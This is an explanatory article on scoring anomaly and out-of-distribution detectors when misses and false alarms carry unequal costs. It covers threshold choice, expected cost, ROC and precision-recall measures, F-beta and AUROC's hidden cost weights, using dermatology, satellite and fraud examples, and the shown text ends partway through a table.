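# Unequal costs of false alarms and misses in anomaly and out-of-distribution detection, and how to score detectors for them

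## Detectors, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Anomaly detection and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection are closely related ways of finding inputs on which a machine-learning model is likely to be unreliable. Inputs similar to the data the model learned from are in-distribution (ID), and inputs outside that range are OOD. A classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs will still answer "cat" or "dog" when shown a car, often with high confidence. A detector runs alongside the model to flag such inputs. It can make two kinds of error, which are rarely equally harmful. A false alarm occurs when it flags an ordinary input, and a miss occurs when it lets an unfamiliar one through.

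Anomaly detection and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection developed somewhat separately. An anomaly detector usually learns from unlabelled normal examples alone and looks for departures from them, such as a fraudulent payment or a network intrusion. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* that an OOD detector is usually added to a classifier with labelled categories and looks for inputs that belong to none of them. Errors are counted the same way in both fields.

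### Score, threshold, fallback

In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) built a classifier that names skin conditions from photographs, using 14,427 cases collected at 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Twenty-six conditions had at least 100 cases each, enough for the classifier to learn them. Another 199 were rarer, some with a single case. A classifier that can name only the 26 common conditions will give one of those names to a patient who has something else. The common conditions are therefore ID here and the rare ones OOD. For the final test, the team used 65 rare conditions that were not in the training data.

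The detector first gives each image a score, which is higher for stranger images. In this system, the network assigns probabilities to the 26 common and 68 rare conditions included in training, and the score is the total probability of the rare ones. The hope is that a condition outside all 94 will also raise this total. A simpler and older method uses the classifier's confidence, treating an input as suspect if even the most likely class gets a low probability.

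A threshold then turns the score into a decision. In the notation of Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, the detector G applies a scoring function S to an input x and compares the result with a threshold λ:

G(x) = 1 (flag as OOD) if S(x) ≥ λ, and 0 (pass as ID) if S(x) < λ.

Some researchers use the opposite but equivalent convention, in which a low score means a strange input and the detector raises an alarm when the score falls below the threshold.

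The last step is the fallback, which is what the system does when the detector flags an input. In the skin case, the system abstains, meaning it withholds its prediction and defers to a clinician. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, mention human intervention and a switch to a more conservative policy as the usual options. One deployed example in the survey by Lu and colleagues is IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI diagnostic system approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. It rejects images that are poor quality or contain anomalies and leaves them to human experts. The fallback largely determines what a false alarm costs.

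### Counting the errors

Suppose such a system receives 1,000 photographs, 800 of them ID and 200 OOD. This split follows the tele-dermatology data behind the skin study, in which the 26 common conditions make up around 80% of cases. The remaining counts are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD (rare condition) | 140 | 60 (misses) | 200 |
| ID (common condition) | 80 (false alarms) | 720 | 800 |
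| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

With OOD as the "positive" class, the one that the detector is looking for, the standard quantities are:

- False positive rate (FPR), the share of ID inputs flagged: 80/800 = 10%.
- True negative rate (TNR), the share of ID inputs passed: 720/800 = 90%, or 1 − FPR.
- False negative rate (FNR), the share of OOD inputs missed: 60/200 = 30%.
- True positive rate (TPR), also known as recall, the share of OOD inputs flagged: 140/200 = 70%, or 1 − FNR.
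- Precision, the share of flags that are right: 140/220 = 64%.
- Prevalence (π), the share of all inputs that are OOD: 200/1,000 = 20%.

Each of the first four measures uses cases from only one class, so the mix of patients doesn't affect them, but it does affect precision. The test set of Guha Roy and colleagues held 1,192 common cases and 937 rare ones, a prevalence of 44% that resulted from how they split the data. A detector with the same 10% FPR and 30% FNR would have 85% precision on that test set. In a clinic where only 1% of images were OOD, its precision would be under 7%, so more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

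Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Here is the same invented detector at three settings:

| Threshold | False alarms (of 800) | Misses (of 200) | FPR | FNR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 120 | 2% | 60% | 83% |
| Middle | 80 | 60 | 10% | 30% | 64% |
| Low | 240 | 20 | 30% | 10% | 43% |

Lowering the threshold can only add flags. New flags on OOD images remove misses, while new flags on ID images add false alarms. If the two groups' scores overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors, so choosing one requires some view of the prevalence of OOD images and how serious each error is.

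On real data, reducing misses can cause many more false alarms. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested a detector called ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their OOD images included house numbers from a dataset called SVHN. With the threshold set at an FPR of 5%, ODIN missed 50.9% of the house numbers. A lower threshold, which they chose using a separate set of OOD images, cut misses to 17.0% but raised false alarms to 19.6%.

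The same two thresholds gave much lower miss rates, 11.4% and 1.9%, on LSUN, a set of scene photographs. The FPR was the same for both OOD datasets because it depends only on the scores of the ID images. A developer can therefore estimate the FPR in advance from ID data, but the FNR depends on which OOD inputs turn up, and nobody knows that beforehand.

### The measures that researchers report

Most papers avoid choosing a threshold, or else choose one by convention.

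The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the most common measure. The curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from the top of the score range to the bottom. The area under it equals the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, counting ties as half. A perfect detector gets 100% and an uninformative one 50%. Connecting the three settings in the table above and the corners of the plot with straight lines gives the invented detector an AUROC of about 87%. AUROC doesn't show which threshold anyone would use, and it includes hidden assumptions about costs.

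Sliding the same threshold and plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve, and the area under it is called AUPR. Precision depends on prevalence, so AUPR does too. Hendrycks and colleagues tested with one OOD example for every five ID examples. An uninformative detector would have an AUPR of about 17% on that mix and 50% on an even mix. Its AUROC would be 50% on both.

AUPR also depends on which class is positive, so some papers report both AUPR-Out, with OOD as positive, and AUPR-In, with ID as positive. The two can differ widely. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which introduced ODIN, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested the confidence-based baseline on a network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. With Gaussian noise images as the OOD data, the baseline had an AUPR-In of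 87.6% and an AUPR-Out of 70.1%.

The third measure is the FPR at 95% TPR, often written FPR95 or FPR@95. With OOD as the positive class, one lowers the threshold until the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, then reports the share of ID inputs it flags at that threshold. Lower values are better. Unlike the two area measures, FPR95 describes a detector at a specific operating point, but the 95% is a convention in the field and seldom reflects how many misses anyone can tolerate.

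### Which class is "positive"?

The last definition holds only if OOD is the positive class, and a good part of the literature has it the other way round. If ID is positive, a "true positive" is an ordinary input that the detector correctly passes, and a "false positive" is an OOD input that it wrongly accepts. The label "FPR at 95% TPR" then covers two different measurements:

| Positive class | Threshold set so that | Figure reported | With OOD as positive, this is |
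|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 95% of OOD inputs are flagged | Share of ID inputs flagged | FPR at 5% FNR |
| ID | 95% of ID inputs are passed | Share of OOD inputs passed | FNR at 5% FPR |

One version measures the false alarm rate when the miss rate is held at 5%, and the other measures the miss rate when the false alarm rate is held at 5%. If we again draw straight lines between the known points for the invented skin detector, the first version gives a false alarm rate of 65% and the second gives a miss rate of 49%.

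Two well-known papers report the false positive rate (FPR) at 95% true positive rate (TPR) but use it to measure different errors, so their results are easy to misread. Liang and colleagues measure the share of OOD images missed when 5% of ordinary images are flagged. Hendrycks and colleagues measure the share of ordinary images flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. Liang and colleagues report 34.7% for the confidence-based baseline and 4.3% for ODIN, with a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on cropped Tiny ImageNet images. Hendrycks and colleagues, also using CIFAR-10, report 34.9% for the same type of baseline and 9.5% for their own method. The baseline figures are close only by coincidence, since the networks and OOD images differ as well as the metrics. The 4.3% and 9.5% can't be used to rank the two methods, because the first is a miss rate and the second is a false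 alarm rate.

Swapping the positive and negative classes and reversing the score doesn't change AUROC. It still measures how often the detector scores the OOD member of a random pair as more anomalous than the ID member.

Papers differ on whether they treat ID or OOD as the positive class, a mismatch that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues pointed out in 2023. *OpenOOD* (2022) took ID as positive, but Zhang and colleagues switched to OOD in version 1.5 of the benchmark a year later. They cite a 2017 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel as precedent, although Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list that paper among those that take ID as positive. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) make their choice clear by writing out every count as a formula, with ID as positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*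 was still using the ID-positive definition in May 2026.

The confusion can also occur within a single definition. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, treats OOD as positive but defines FPR@95 as the FPR when 95% of the ID data is correctly classified. Taken literally, this FPR is always 5%, because the false positives are the remaining 5% of ID images. The intended measure may be the share of OOD images missed, or the 95% may be meant to refer to OOD images. Lu and colleagues define FPR@95 as the share of OOD samples mistaken for ID, which is a miss rate, but then describe it as a guide to a model's propensity for "false alarms".

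From here on, OOD is the positive class. "FPR" means the fraction of ordinary inputs that are flagged, and "FNR" means the fraction of unfamiliar inputs that are missed, regardless of the names used in the original paper.

### Which error costs more?

Which error is worse depends on the application, and in the skin case it seems to be a miss. Guha Roy and colleagues set a penalty of 1 point for giving a rare condition the name of a common one, and 0.5 for abstaining on a common condition that the model could have handled. The penalty for a miss is therefore twice that for a false alarm, a cost ratio (k) of 2. They reasoned that a wrong answer can erode the user's trust, while a person who gets no answer can still seek advice elsewhere. A dermatologist checked the choices, though the team describes the numbers as qualitative approximations. The flat penalty also ignores large differences in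 severity. Of the 937 rare cases in the test set, 64 involved conditions that could cause permanent impairment or death if left untreated, and 577 involved conditions that would cause temporary discomfort at worst.

Spacecraft operations lean the other way. Engineers on the ground watch streams of measurements from a satellite, and each alarm can set off an investigation. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, designed their evaluation around the needs of these engineers and gave first priority to a measure called the F0.5 score. It combines precision P and recall R, counted over whole events, as

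F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R),

which puts more weight on precision than on recall. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026), a later study on the same benchmark, uses the score for the explicit reason that unnecessary investigations can consume substantial engineering resources. This is a preference about direction and not a measured cost ratio, and a missed fault on a satellite could of course be very expensive.

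Which detector scores best still depends on how strongly precision is preferred over recall. On a subset of channels from one mission, Kotowski and colleagues compared two versions of a detector that forecasts the telemetry and looks for large forecasting errors. The first caught 89% of the annotated events with 15% precision, for an F0.5 of 0.18. The second, which prunes its detections, caught 42% with 99.9% precision, for an F0.5 of 0.79, and they named it the best algorithm for that mission.

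## Theory of expected cost at a chosen threshold

One formula gives the average cost of running a detector, once someone has put a cost on each error. The chance that an input leads to a miss is π · FNR, and the chance that it leads to a false alarm is (1 − π) · FPR. If one miss costs c_miss and one false alarm costs c_alarm, then

expected cost per input = π · c_miss · FNR + (1 − π) · c_alarm · FPR.

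Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, use this formula to compare classifiers whose future working conditions are uncertain. Dividing it by c_alarm measures cost in units of one false alarm and leaves only the cost ratio k:

π · k · FNR + (1 − π) · FPR.

The division doesn't change which detector or threshold is cheapest, so a developer can often work with k alone.

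The table applies this to the hypothetical skin detector from the previous section, which receives 800 ID and 200 OOD images. Costs are totals for the 1,000 images, with one false alarm costing 1.

| Setting | False alarms | Misses | Cost at k = 0.5 | Cost at k = 2 | Cost at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 16 | 120 | 76 | 256 | 1,216 |
| Middle threshold | 80 | 60 | 110 | 200 | 680 |
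| Low threshold | 240 | 20 | 250 | 280 | 440 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 200 | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Flag everything | 800 | 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

The middle threshold has the lowest expected cost when a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm (k = 2), the ratio that Guha Roy and colleagues chose. The high threshold has the lowest expected cost when a miss costs half as much as a false alarm, and the low threshold does when a miss costs ten times as much.

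The formula assigns no cost to correct decisions, so c_miss and c_alarm must stand for the extra cost of each error over the correct decision on the same input. This matters because a correct flag also takes up a clinician's time. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, advises measuring every outcome from the same baseline, such as the situation before the decision. Suppose a clinician's review costs $20 whatever the image shows, and a wrong answer about a rare condition costs $200. A miss then costs $180 more than a correct flag, and a false alarm costs $20 more than a correct pass, so k is 180/20 = 9, not 200/20 = 10. If the wrong answer cost only $30, k would be 0.5 instead of 1.5, and a false alarm would be the more costly error.

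### The best rule for a single input

Let q be the probability that a particular input x is OOD, given everything the detector can observe about it. Passing x is a mistake only if x is OOD, so passing has an expected cost of q · c_miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q) · c_alarm. Flagging is at least as cheap as passing when

(1 − q) · c_alarm ≤ q · c_miss, or equivalently q ≥ c_alarm / (c_alarm + c_miss) = 1/(1 + k).

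Choosing the action with the lower expected cost for each input also gives the lowest average cost of any rule based on the same information. Elkan derives this threshold for two-class decisions in general. The threshold is 50% at k = 1, 33% at k = 2, 9% at k = 10 and 0.1% at k = 1,000. When k is high, most inputs just above the threshold are ordinary, but flagging them still has the lower expected cost. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

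Prevalence doesn't appear in this threshold because q already includes it. Bayes' rule takes it out again. Write p_ood(x) for the probability density of x among OOD inputs, meaning roughly how common such an input is among them, and p_id(x) for its density among ID inputs. Then

q/(1 − q) = [π/(1 − π)] · [p_ood(x)/p_id(x)].

Since q ≥ 1/(1 + k) is the same condition as q/(1 − q) ≥ 1/k, the rule becomes

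flag x when p_ood(x)/p_id(x) ≥ (1 − π)/(π · k).

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio. With k = 2 and a prevalence of 20%, the ratio has to reach 2. With the same k in a clinic where only 1% of images are OOD, it has to reach 49.5, so it may be right to flag an image in one place but not in the other.

This causes problems when a developer uses probabilities from one setting in another. Elkan proves a correction formula equivalent to multiplying the odds q/(1 − q) by the new value of π/(1 − π) and dividing by the old one. An image with a 50% chance of being OOD in a test set with 44% prevalence, as in the skin study, has a chance of about 1.3% in a clinic with 1% prevalence. At k = 10 the threshold is 9%, so the right decision changes from flagging the image to passing it. The correction assumes that ID inputs look the same in both settings, that OOD inputs do too, and that only their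 proportions differ. The assumption about OOD inputs is strong because a new setting may bring different kinds.

### The same rule as a slope

Most detector scores aren't probabilities. A developer who has only a raw score can instead use the previous section's ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR, to find the threshold.

Lowering the threshold a little raises the TPR by a small amount ΔTPR and the FPR by a small amount ΔFPR. The change saves π · c_miss · ΔTPR in misses and adds (1 − π) · c_alarm · ΔFPR in false alarms. It pays for itself as long as

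ΔTPR/ΔFPR ≥ (1 − π)/(π · k).

The left-hand side is the slope of the ROC curve. If the curve starts steep and flattens steadily, the best threshold is where the slope has fallen to (1 − π)/(π · k).

This result comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals before psychologists and medical researchers adopted it. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit the result to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. They also explain that it matches the rule for single inputs because the slope at any threshold equals the likelihood ratio of the score there. Their example uses the pressure inside an eye as the score for detecting glaucoma. A pressure of 30 is about twice as common in diseased eyes as in healthy ones, so the slope there is 2. At 20, the slope is one half. The best threshold is 30 if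 a third of the eyes are diseased and both errors cost the same, but 20 if half are diseased and being right about a diseased eye matters twice as much as being right about a healthy one.

The medical literature uses the same rule in different notation. *A comparison of C/B ratios* (1999), a review of medical studies, gives the best slope as (C/B) · (1 − π)/π. Here C is the net cost of treating a healthy person and B is the net benefit of treating a sick one, so C/B is 1/k.

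When a detector has only a few settings, the curve is a chain of straight segments. For the skin detector, the segments connect flagging nothing, the high, middle and low thresholds, and flagging everything, in that order, with slopes of 20, 3.75, 1 and 0.14. At 20% prevalence the required slope is 4/k, so the middle threshold has the lowest expected cost for k between about 1.1 and 4, and the low threshold does for k between 4 and 28. All values of k within one of these ranges lead to the same choice of threshold, so a rough estimate is often enough.

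The slopes also show when the detector isn't worth using. At 1% prevalence and k = 2, the required slope is 49.5, which is steeper than any segment, so the clinic would do better to flag nothing than to use any of the three thresholds.

### Two detectors with the same mean error

Suppose detector A has an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 20%, and detector B has an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 5%. Both have a mean error rate of 12.5%, so a score that weights the two rates equally gives a tie. Their expected costs, in units of one false alarm, are

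A: 0.20 · πk + 0.05 · (1 − π)

B: 0.05 · πk + 0.20 · (1 − π).

Subtracting the second expected cost from the first gives 0.15 · [πk − (1 − π)]. A has the lower expected cost when this difference is negative, that is, when k is below (1 − π)/π. At a prevalence of 1%, the break-even value of k is 99. The table compares the detectors at this prevalence with the two policies that need no detector.

| Policy | k = 10 | k = 99 | k = 1,000 |
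|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.0695 | 0.2475 | 2.05 |
| Detector B | 0.203 | 0.2475 | 0.698 |
| Flag nothing | 0.10 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Flag everything | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

At k = 10, B's expected cost is nearly three times A's and twice that of having no detector. A developer who hears that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm might still pick B, because it misses only a quarter as many OOD inputs as A. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 are OOD, and A misses 20 of them while B misses 5. Preventing those 15 misses saves the equivalent of 150 false alarms, but B raises 1,485 more false alarms than A on the 9,900 ID inputs (1,980 against 495).

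At k = 1,000 the order reverses. B's expected cost is about a third of A's, and A's is twice that of flagging everything. Flagging nothing has the lowest expected cost up to a k of about 6, A from there to 99, B from 99 to about 1,580, and flagging everything beyond that.

A weight on error rates is therefore not a cost ratio. Drummond and Holte (2006), in *Cost Curves*, separate the two by merging prevalence and cost into one weight. In the notation used here, the weight on misses is

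w = πk / (πk + 1 − π),

and the expected cost, divided by its largest possible value, is w · FNR + (1 − w) · FPR. At 1% prevalence and k = 10, w is only 9%, so the false alarm rate should get ten times the weight of the miss rate. Someone who instead gives the miss rate ten times the weight of the false alarm rate is assuming that one miss costs as much as 990 false alarms.

Many cost formulas omit prevalence. Provost and Fawcett observe that most published work on cost-sensitive classification ranked classifiers by multiplying each error rate by its cost and adding the results. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, write the cost-based version of OOD detection in the same way, as c₁ · FPR + c₂ · FNR, with c₁/c₂ as the best threshold on the likelihood ratio. This formula is correct if c₁ and c₂ already include prevalence. If they are just the costs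 of one false alarm and one miss, the formula gives the best threshold for a stream that is half OOD.

It is also easy to forget to compare a detector with flagging nothing or everything. Drummond and Holte approximately repeated an earlier study's experiments, which tested decision trees on a dataset of sonar echoes at cost ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10. At ratios of 5 and 10, their trees cost more than putting every example in the same class. In *Severe Class Imbalance*, the same researchers argue that rare positives make this test much harder to pass, since noise in the data limits how far any algorithm can reduce its errors. If the prevalence in the example fell from 1% to 0.1%, a miss would have to cost more than about 62 false alarms, rather than about 6, for A to beat flagging nothing.

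### Why costs leave the ideal score unchanged

Unequal costs might seem to call for a different kind of detector, with a score designed to avoid the more expensive error. A classical result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that with perfect knowledge of the two distributions they don't. It states that, among all detectors with an FPR no higher than some limit α, none has a higher TPR than the one that flags the inputs with the largest likelihood ratios p_ood(x)/p_id(x), with a threshold τ that brings the FPR to exactly α. (If many inputs tie at the threshold, the detector may have to flag some of them at random.)

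Suppose a rival detector has the same FPR as the likelihood-ratio detector. The likelihood-ratio detector flags one group of inputs that the rival passes, and the rival flags a second group that the likelihood-ratio detector passes. Because the FPRs are equal, the two groups contain equal shares of the ID inputs. Every input in the first group has a ratio of at least τ, so that group's share of the OOD inputs is at least τ times its share of the ID inputs. Every input in the second group has a ratio of at most τ, so its share of the OOD inputs is at most τ times that same ID share. The second group therefore contains no more of the OOD inputs than the first, and the rival can't catch more OOD inputs than the likelihood-ratio detector.

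The lemma holds at every α, so one score is best at every false alarm rate. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the same score is best whether a developer fixes one error rate or weighs the two by cost, and only the threshold differs. If a hospital that fears misses and a satellite operator that fears false alarms had the same distributions of ID and OOD inputs, they would want the same ranking of inputs from most to least suspicious but would set different thresholds. This holds when misses and false alarms are the only errors and each has a fixed cost. If the cost of abstaining also depends on whether the model the detector guards would have been right, the ideal score can change.

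Developers can't compute the ideal score because p_ood is unknown, so they use substitutes such as the classifier's confidence. Each substitute follows the likelihood ratio more closely for some inputs than for others. One detector may pick out the most obvious OOD inputs with hardly any false alarms but fail to separate the subtle ones from ordinary inputs. Another may have more false alarms among its highest-ranked inputs but leave fewer OOD inputs near the bottom of its ranking. Their ROC curves then cross, and the first detector is better when the costs and prevalence give a steep slope, while the second is better when the slope is shallow.

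Provost and Fawcett handle crossing curves by drawing the convex hull, the outline a string would make if stretched over the top of all the curves. A detector with no point on the hull is never the only one with the lowest expected cost, whatever the error costs and prevalence. In their example, this rules out two of four classifiers. The choice among the remaining points depends on the slope. With five ID inputs for every OOD input, the slope is 5 if the two errors cost the same and 1/5 if a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm. Provost and Fawcett recommend keeping every classifier on the hull and choosing among them once the system is in use and the conditions are clearer.

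A single pair of error rates for each detector isn't enough to tell whether their ROC curves cross. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical ways of reading mammograms. One finds 80% of cancers with an FPR of 20%, and the other finds 95% with an FPR of 50%. The two could be equally accurate but use different thresholds, or one could be more accurate. The same ambiguity applies to detectors A and B. If both points lie on the same ROC curve, a change in costs is a reason to move the threshold rather than replace the detector.

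### When prevalence or cost is uncertain

Drummond and Holte distinguish the prevalence in the training data, in the test data and in use. Only the last belongs in the expected-cost formula, and it has usually not been measured. In their example, a public dataset for recognising certain sites in DNA has equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but the ratio in real DNA is closer to 1 to 20. Detectors with the error rates of A and B would tie at k = 1 on the dataset and at k = 20 in use.

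Prevalence and cost affect the choice of threshold only through the combination πk/(1 − π). Not knowing whether OOD inputs make up 0.1% or 1% of the stream therefore has about the same effect as not knowing k to within a factor of ten. If k is 50, this uncertainty doesn't affect the choice between A and B, because A has the lower expected cost at both prevalences, though flagging nothing has a slightly lower cost than A at 0.1%. If k is 200, A has the lower expected cost at 0.1% and B at 1%, so the choice depends on the prevalence, which the developer doesn't know.

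A developer who is unsure of the prevalence π can average the expected cost over its possible values. For detectors with fixed thresholds and a known k, expected cost is linear in π, so the average depends only on the mean prevalence. If 0.1% and 1% are equally likely, the mean is 0.55%, and at k = 200 A has an expected cost of 0.270 per input and B 0.254. B's is slightly lower because its advantage at 1% is larger than A's at 0.1%. A developer who can measure the prevalence later would do better to postpone the choice, or to adjust the threshold after measuring it.

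When costs are uncertain, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* to average a classifier's cost over only the range of cost ratios that experts find plausible. One medical example they mention is a probability threshold between 5% and 20%. The best threshold is 1/(1 + k), where k is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, so this range corresponds to k between 4 and 19.

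### Misses that differ in severity

A single c_miss treats all OOD inputs alike, as the flat penalty in the skin study did. The remedy is to sort OOD inputs into severity classes. If class s makes up a share π_s of all inputs, a miss in that class costs c_s, and the detector misses a share FNR_s of it, then

expected cost = Σ_s π_s · c_s · FNR_s + (1 − π) · c_alarm · FPR,

where the π_s add up to π.

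Two detectors with the same overall error rates can then have very different costs. About 7% of the rare cases in the skin study's test set fell into the most serious group, which would be 14 of the 200 OOD images in the invented example. Suppose missing one of these costs as much as 100 false alarms, and missing any other OOD image costs as much as 2. Two detectors each raise 80 false alarms and miss 60 OOD images. The first misses 2 serious cases and 58 others, for a total cost of 396. The second misses 12 serious cases and 48 others, for a total of 1,376. Using the average cost of 8.86 for every miss would give both detectors a total of 612.

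Severity also changes the best rule. Passing x now has an expected cost of Σ_s c_s · P(s | x), where P(s | x) is the probability that x belongs to class s. Writing k_s for c_s/c_alarm, the rule is to flag x when

Σ_s k_s · P(s | x) ≥ P(ID | x).

With the costs above, an image with a 1% chance of showing a serious rare condition and a 3% chance of showing a milder one has an expected miss cost of 1.06 and an expected false-alarm cost of 0.96, so the system should flag it. An image with no chance of a serious condition and a 30% chance of a milder rare one has expected costs of 0.60 and 0.70, so the system should let it pass, even though it is far more likely to be OOD (30% against 4%). The ordinary likelihood ratio is therefore not the ideal score when some misses are worse than others. Multiplying every c_s by the same factor only moves the threshold, but changing the severities relative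 to one another reorders the inputs.

Sometimes the severity is available before the system decides. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the full amount by approving a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount by approving a legitimate one. For a $100 payment, a miss costs $120 more than the correct decision and a false alarm $22 more, so the bank should refuse if the chance of fraud is above 15%. For a $5,000 payment, the figures are $5,020 and $120, and the threshold falls to 2.3%.

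A skin classifier can't look up the cost of an error, because the severity depends on the condition it can't identify. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (2001), Elkan describes work with Bianca Zadrozny on problems where both the cost of an error and the probability of each class vary between examples and are unknown for new ones, so a system has to learn to estimate both. For OOD inputs, the developer would need examples of the serious cases, which may not exist in any collected data.

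## Theory of the cost assumptions inside summary scores

Papers that compare detectors usually report a summary score rather than an expected cost, because the comparison isn't tied to a single application and so there is no prevalence or cost ratio to put into the formula. Any score that ranks detectors still trades misses against false alarms at some rate, whether or not anyone chose that rate, and for most scores a little algebra is enough to derive it.

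### Scores at a single threshold

Accuracy is the share of all inputs that the detector handles correctly, so

1 − accuracy = π · FNR + (1 − π) · FPR.

The error rate (1 − accuracy) is the expected cost at the test set's prevalence when a miss and a false alarm cost the same (k = 1). Flores and colleagues give prostate cancer screening as a case where equal costs make no sense, because a miss may lead to death and a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Balanced accuracy, the mean of TPR and TNR, also implies a cost ratio, even though prevalence isn't in its formula. It weights the two error rates equally, which implies k = (1 − π)/π, where π is the prevalence. A miss therefore counts as 4 times as costly as a false alarm at 20% prevalence, and 99 times as costly at 1%.

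The FPR at 95% TPR does not include costs. It ranks detectors correctly for anyone who would run all of them at a 5% miss rate, but few people would. The invented skin detector has an FPR of 65% at that miss rate. With 20% prevalence and k = 2, that threshold has a cost of 540 per 1,000 images, compared with 200 for the middle threshold. It is among the lowest-cost thresholds only if k is 28, and this value would be different for a detector with a differently shaped ROC curve.

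### What beta weights

The F0.5 score from the satellite benchmark belongs to a family that combines precision P and recall R:

F_β = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R).

Setting β to 1 gives the F1 score, and a larger β favours recall. In terms of counts, with TP for OOD inputs caught, FN for misses and FP for false alarms,

F_β = (1 + β²) · TP / [(1 + β²) · TP + β² · FN + FP].

Since β² multiplies the misses, it looks like a cost ratio. But the catches also appear in the formula, and rearranging it gives

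1/F_β − 1 = (FP + β² · FN) / [(1 + β²) · TP].

F-beta therefore ranks detectors by weighted errors per true positive, while expected cost depends on the weighted errors alone. *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) points out this difference for F1 and adds that practitioners seldom use the weighted versions because it isn't obvious how to turn costs into a β.

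The rate of exchange follows from the same formula. With the number of OOD inputs fixed, one more catch makes up for (1 + β²)/F_β − 1 more false alarms. This is the implied k, and it depends on how good the detector already is:

| Value of the score | Implied k for F0.5 | Implied k for F1 | Implied k for F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 5.3 | 9 | 24 |

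The two satellite detectors had F0.5 scores of 0.79 and 0.18. If those scores came from plain counts, the implied k would be about 0.6 for the better detector and 5.9 for the weaker one. An operator who chose F0.5 to avoid false alarms would then be accepting nearly six of them for one more detected event when tuning the weaker detector.

Setting β² equal to k can also lead to the wrong threshold. Suppose a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm in the skin example. The middle threshold costs 260 and the low threshold 300, so the middle one is better. But with β² = 3, F-beta is higher for the low threshold (0.71) than for the middle one (0.68).

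### The two areas

AUROC and AUPR are both averages over the same thresholds, which are the scores of the OOD inputs. AUROC is the average TNR at those thresholds, and AUPR is the average precision.

An added false alarm lowers precision much more when there are few false alarms already. Suppose the prevalence is 1% and the threshold catches half of the OOD inputs. If the FPR rises from 0 to 1%, precision falls from 100% to 34%. If it rises from 20% to 21%, precision falls from 2.5% to 2.3%. Both changes add 9.9 false alarms per 1,000 inputs, so they cost the same. AUPR therefore rewards a detector mostly for having few ordinary inputs at the very top of its ranking. This suits someone who will only look there, but AUPR matches no fixed cost ratio. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) notes that AUPR is still used in medicine despite criticism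 that it lacks a clear theoretical justification.

AUROC counts both of those increases in FPR equally, and for a long time researchers took it to be neutral about costs. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that it is worse than neutral. The argument needs one more piece of notation. Let c be the false alarm's share of the combined cost of the two errors:

c = c_alarm / (c_alarm + c_miss) = 1/(1 + k).

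This is also the best threshold on the probability that an input is OOD, as the previous section showed. The expected cost, in units of c_alarm + c_miss, is then

R(c) = c · (1 − π) · FPR + (1 − c) · π · FNR,

with both error rates taken at the best threshold for that c. (Hand's paper defines c as the miss's share, which swaps c and 1 − c.)

Someone who doesn't know c can still say which values are plausible and average R(c) over them. Hand asked which set of weights on c would turn this average into AUROC. The answer is the distribution of the detector's own scores, once they are on a probability scale. Choose an input at random from the whole stream, ID and OOD together, and take its probability of being OOD as the value of c. Averaged over all inputs,

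average R(c) = 2 · π · (1 − π) · (1 − AUROC).

The false-alarm part of the average is π(1 − π) times the chance that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input, which is 1 − AUROC. The miss part is the same size, so the average is 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC). This result holds for concave ROC curves. For others, it applies to the area under the curve's convex hull.

A higher AUROC therefore means a lower average cost, but each detector supplies its own weights for the average. Detectors A and B from the previous section make this concrete. A has an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 20%, and B has these the other way round. If each offers only that one threshold, both have an AUROC of 87.5%. At 20% prevalence, the averages behind those two figures are:

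| Detector | Lower cost ratio and its weight | Higher cost ratio and its weight |
|---|---|---|
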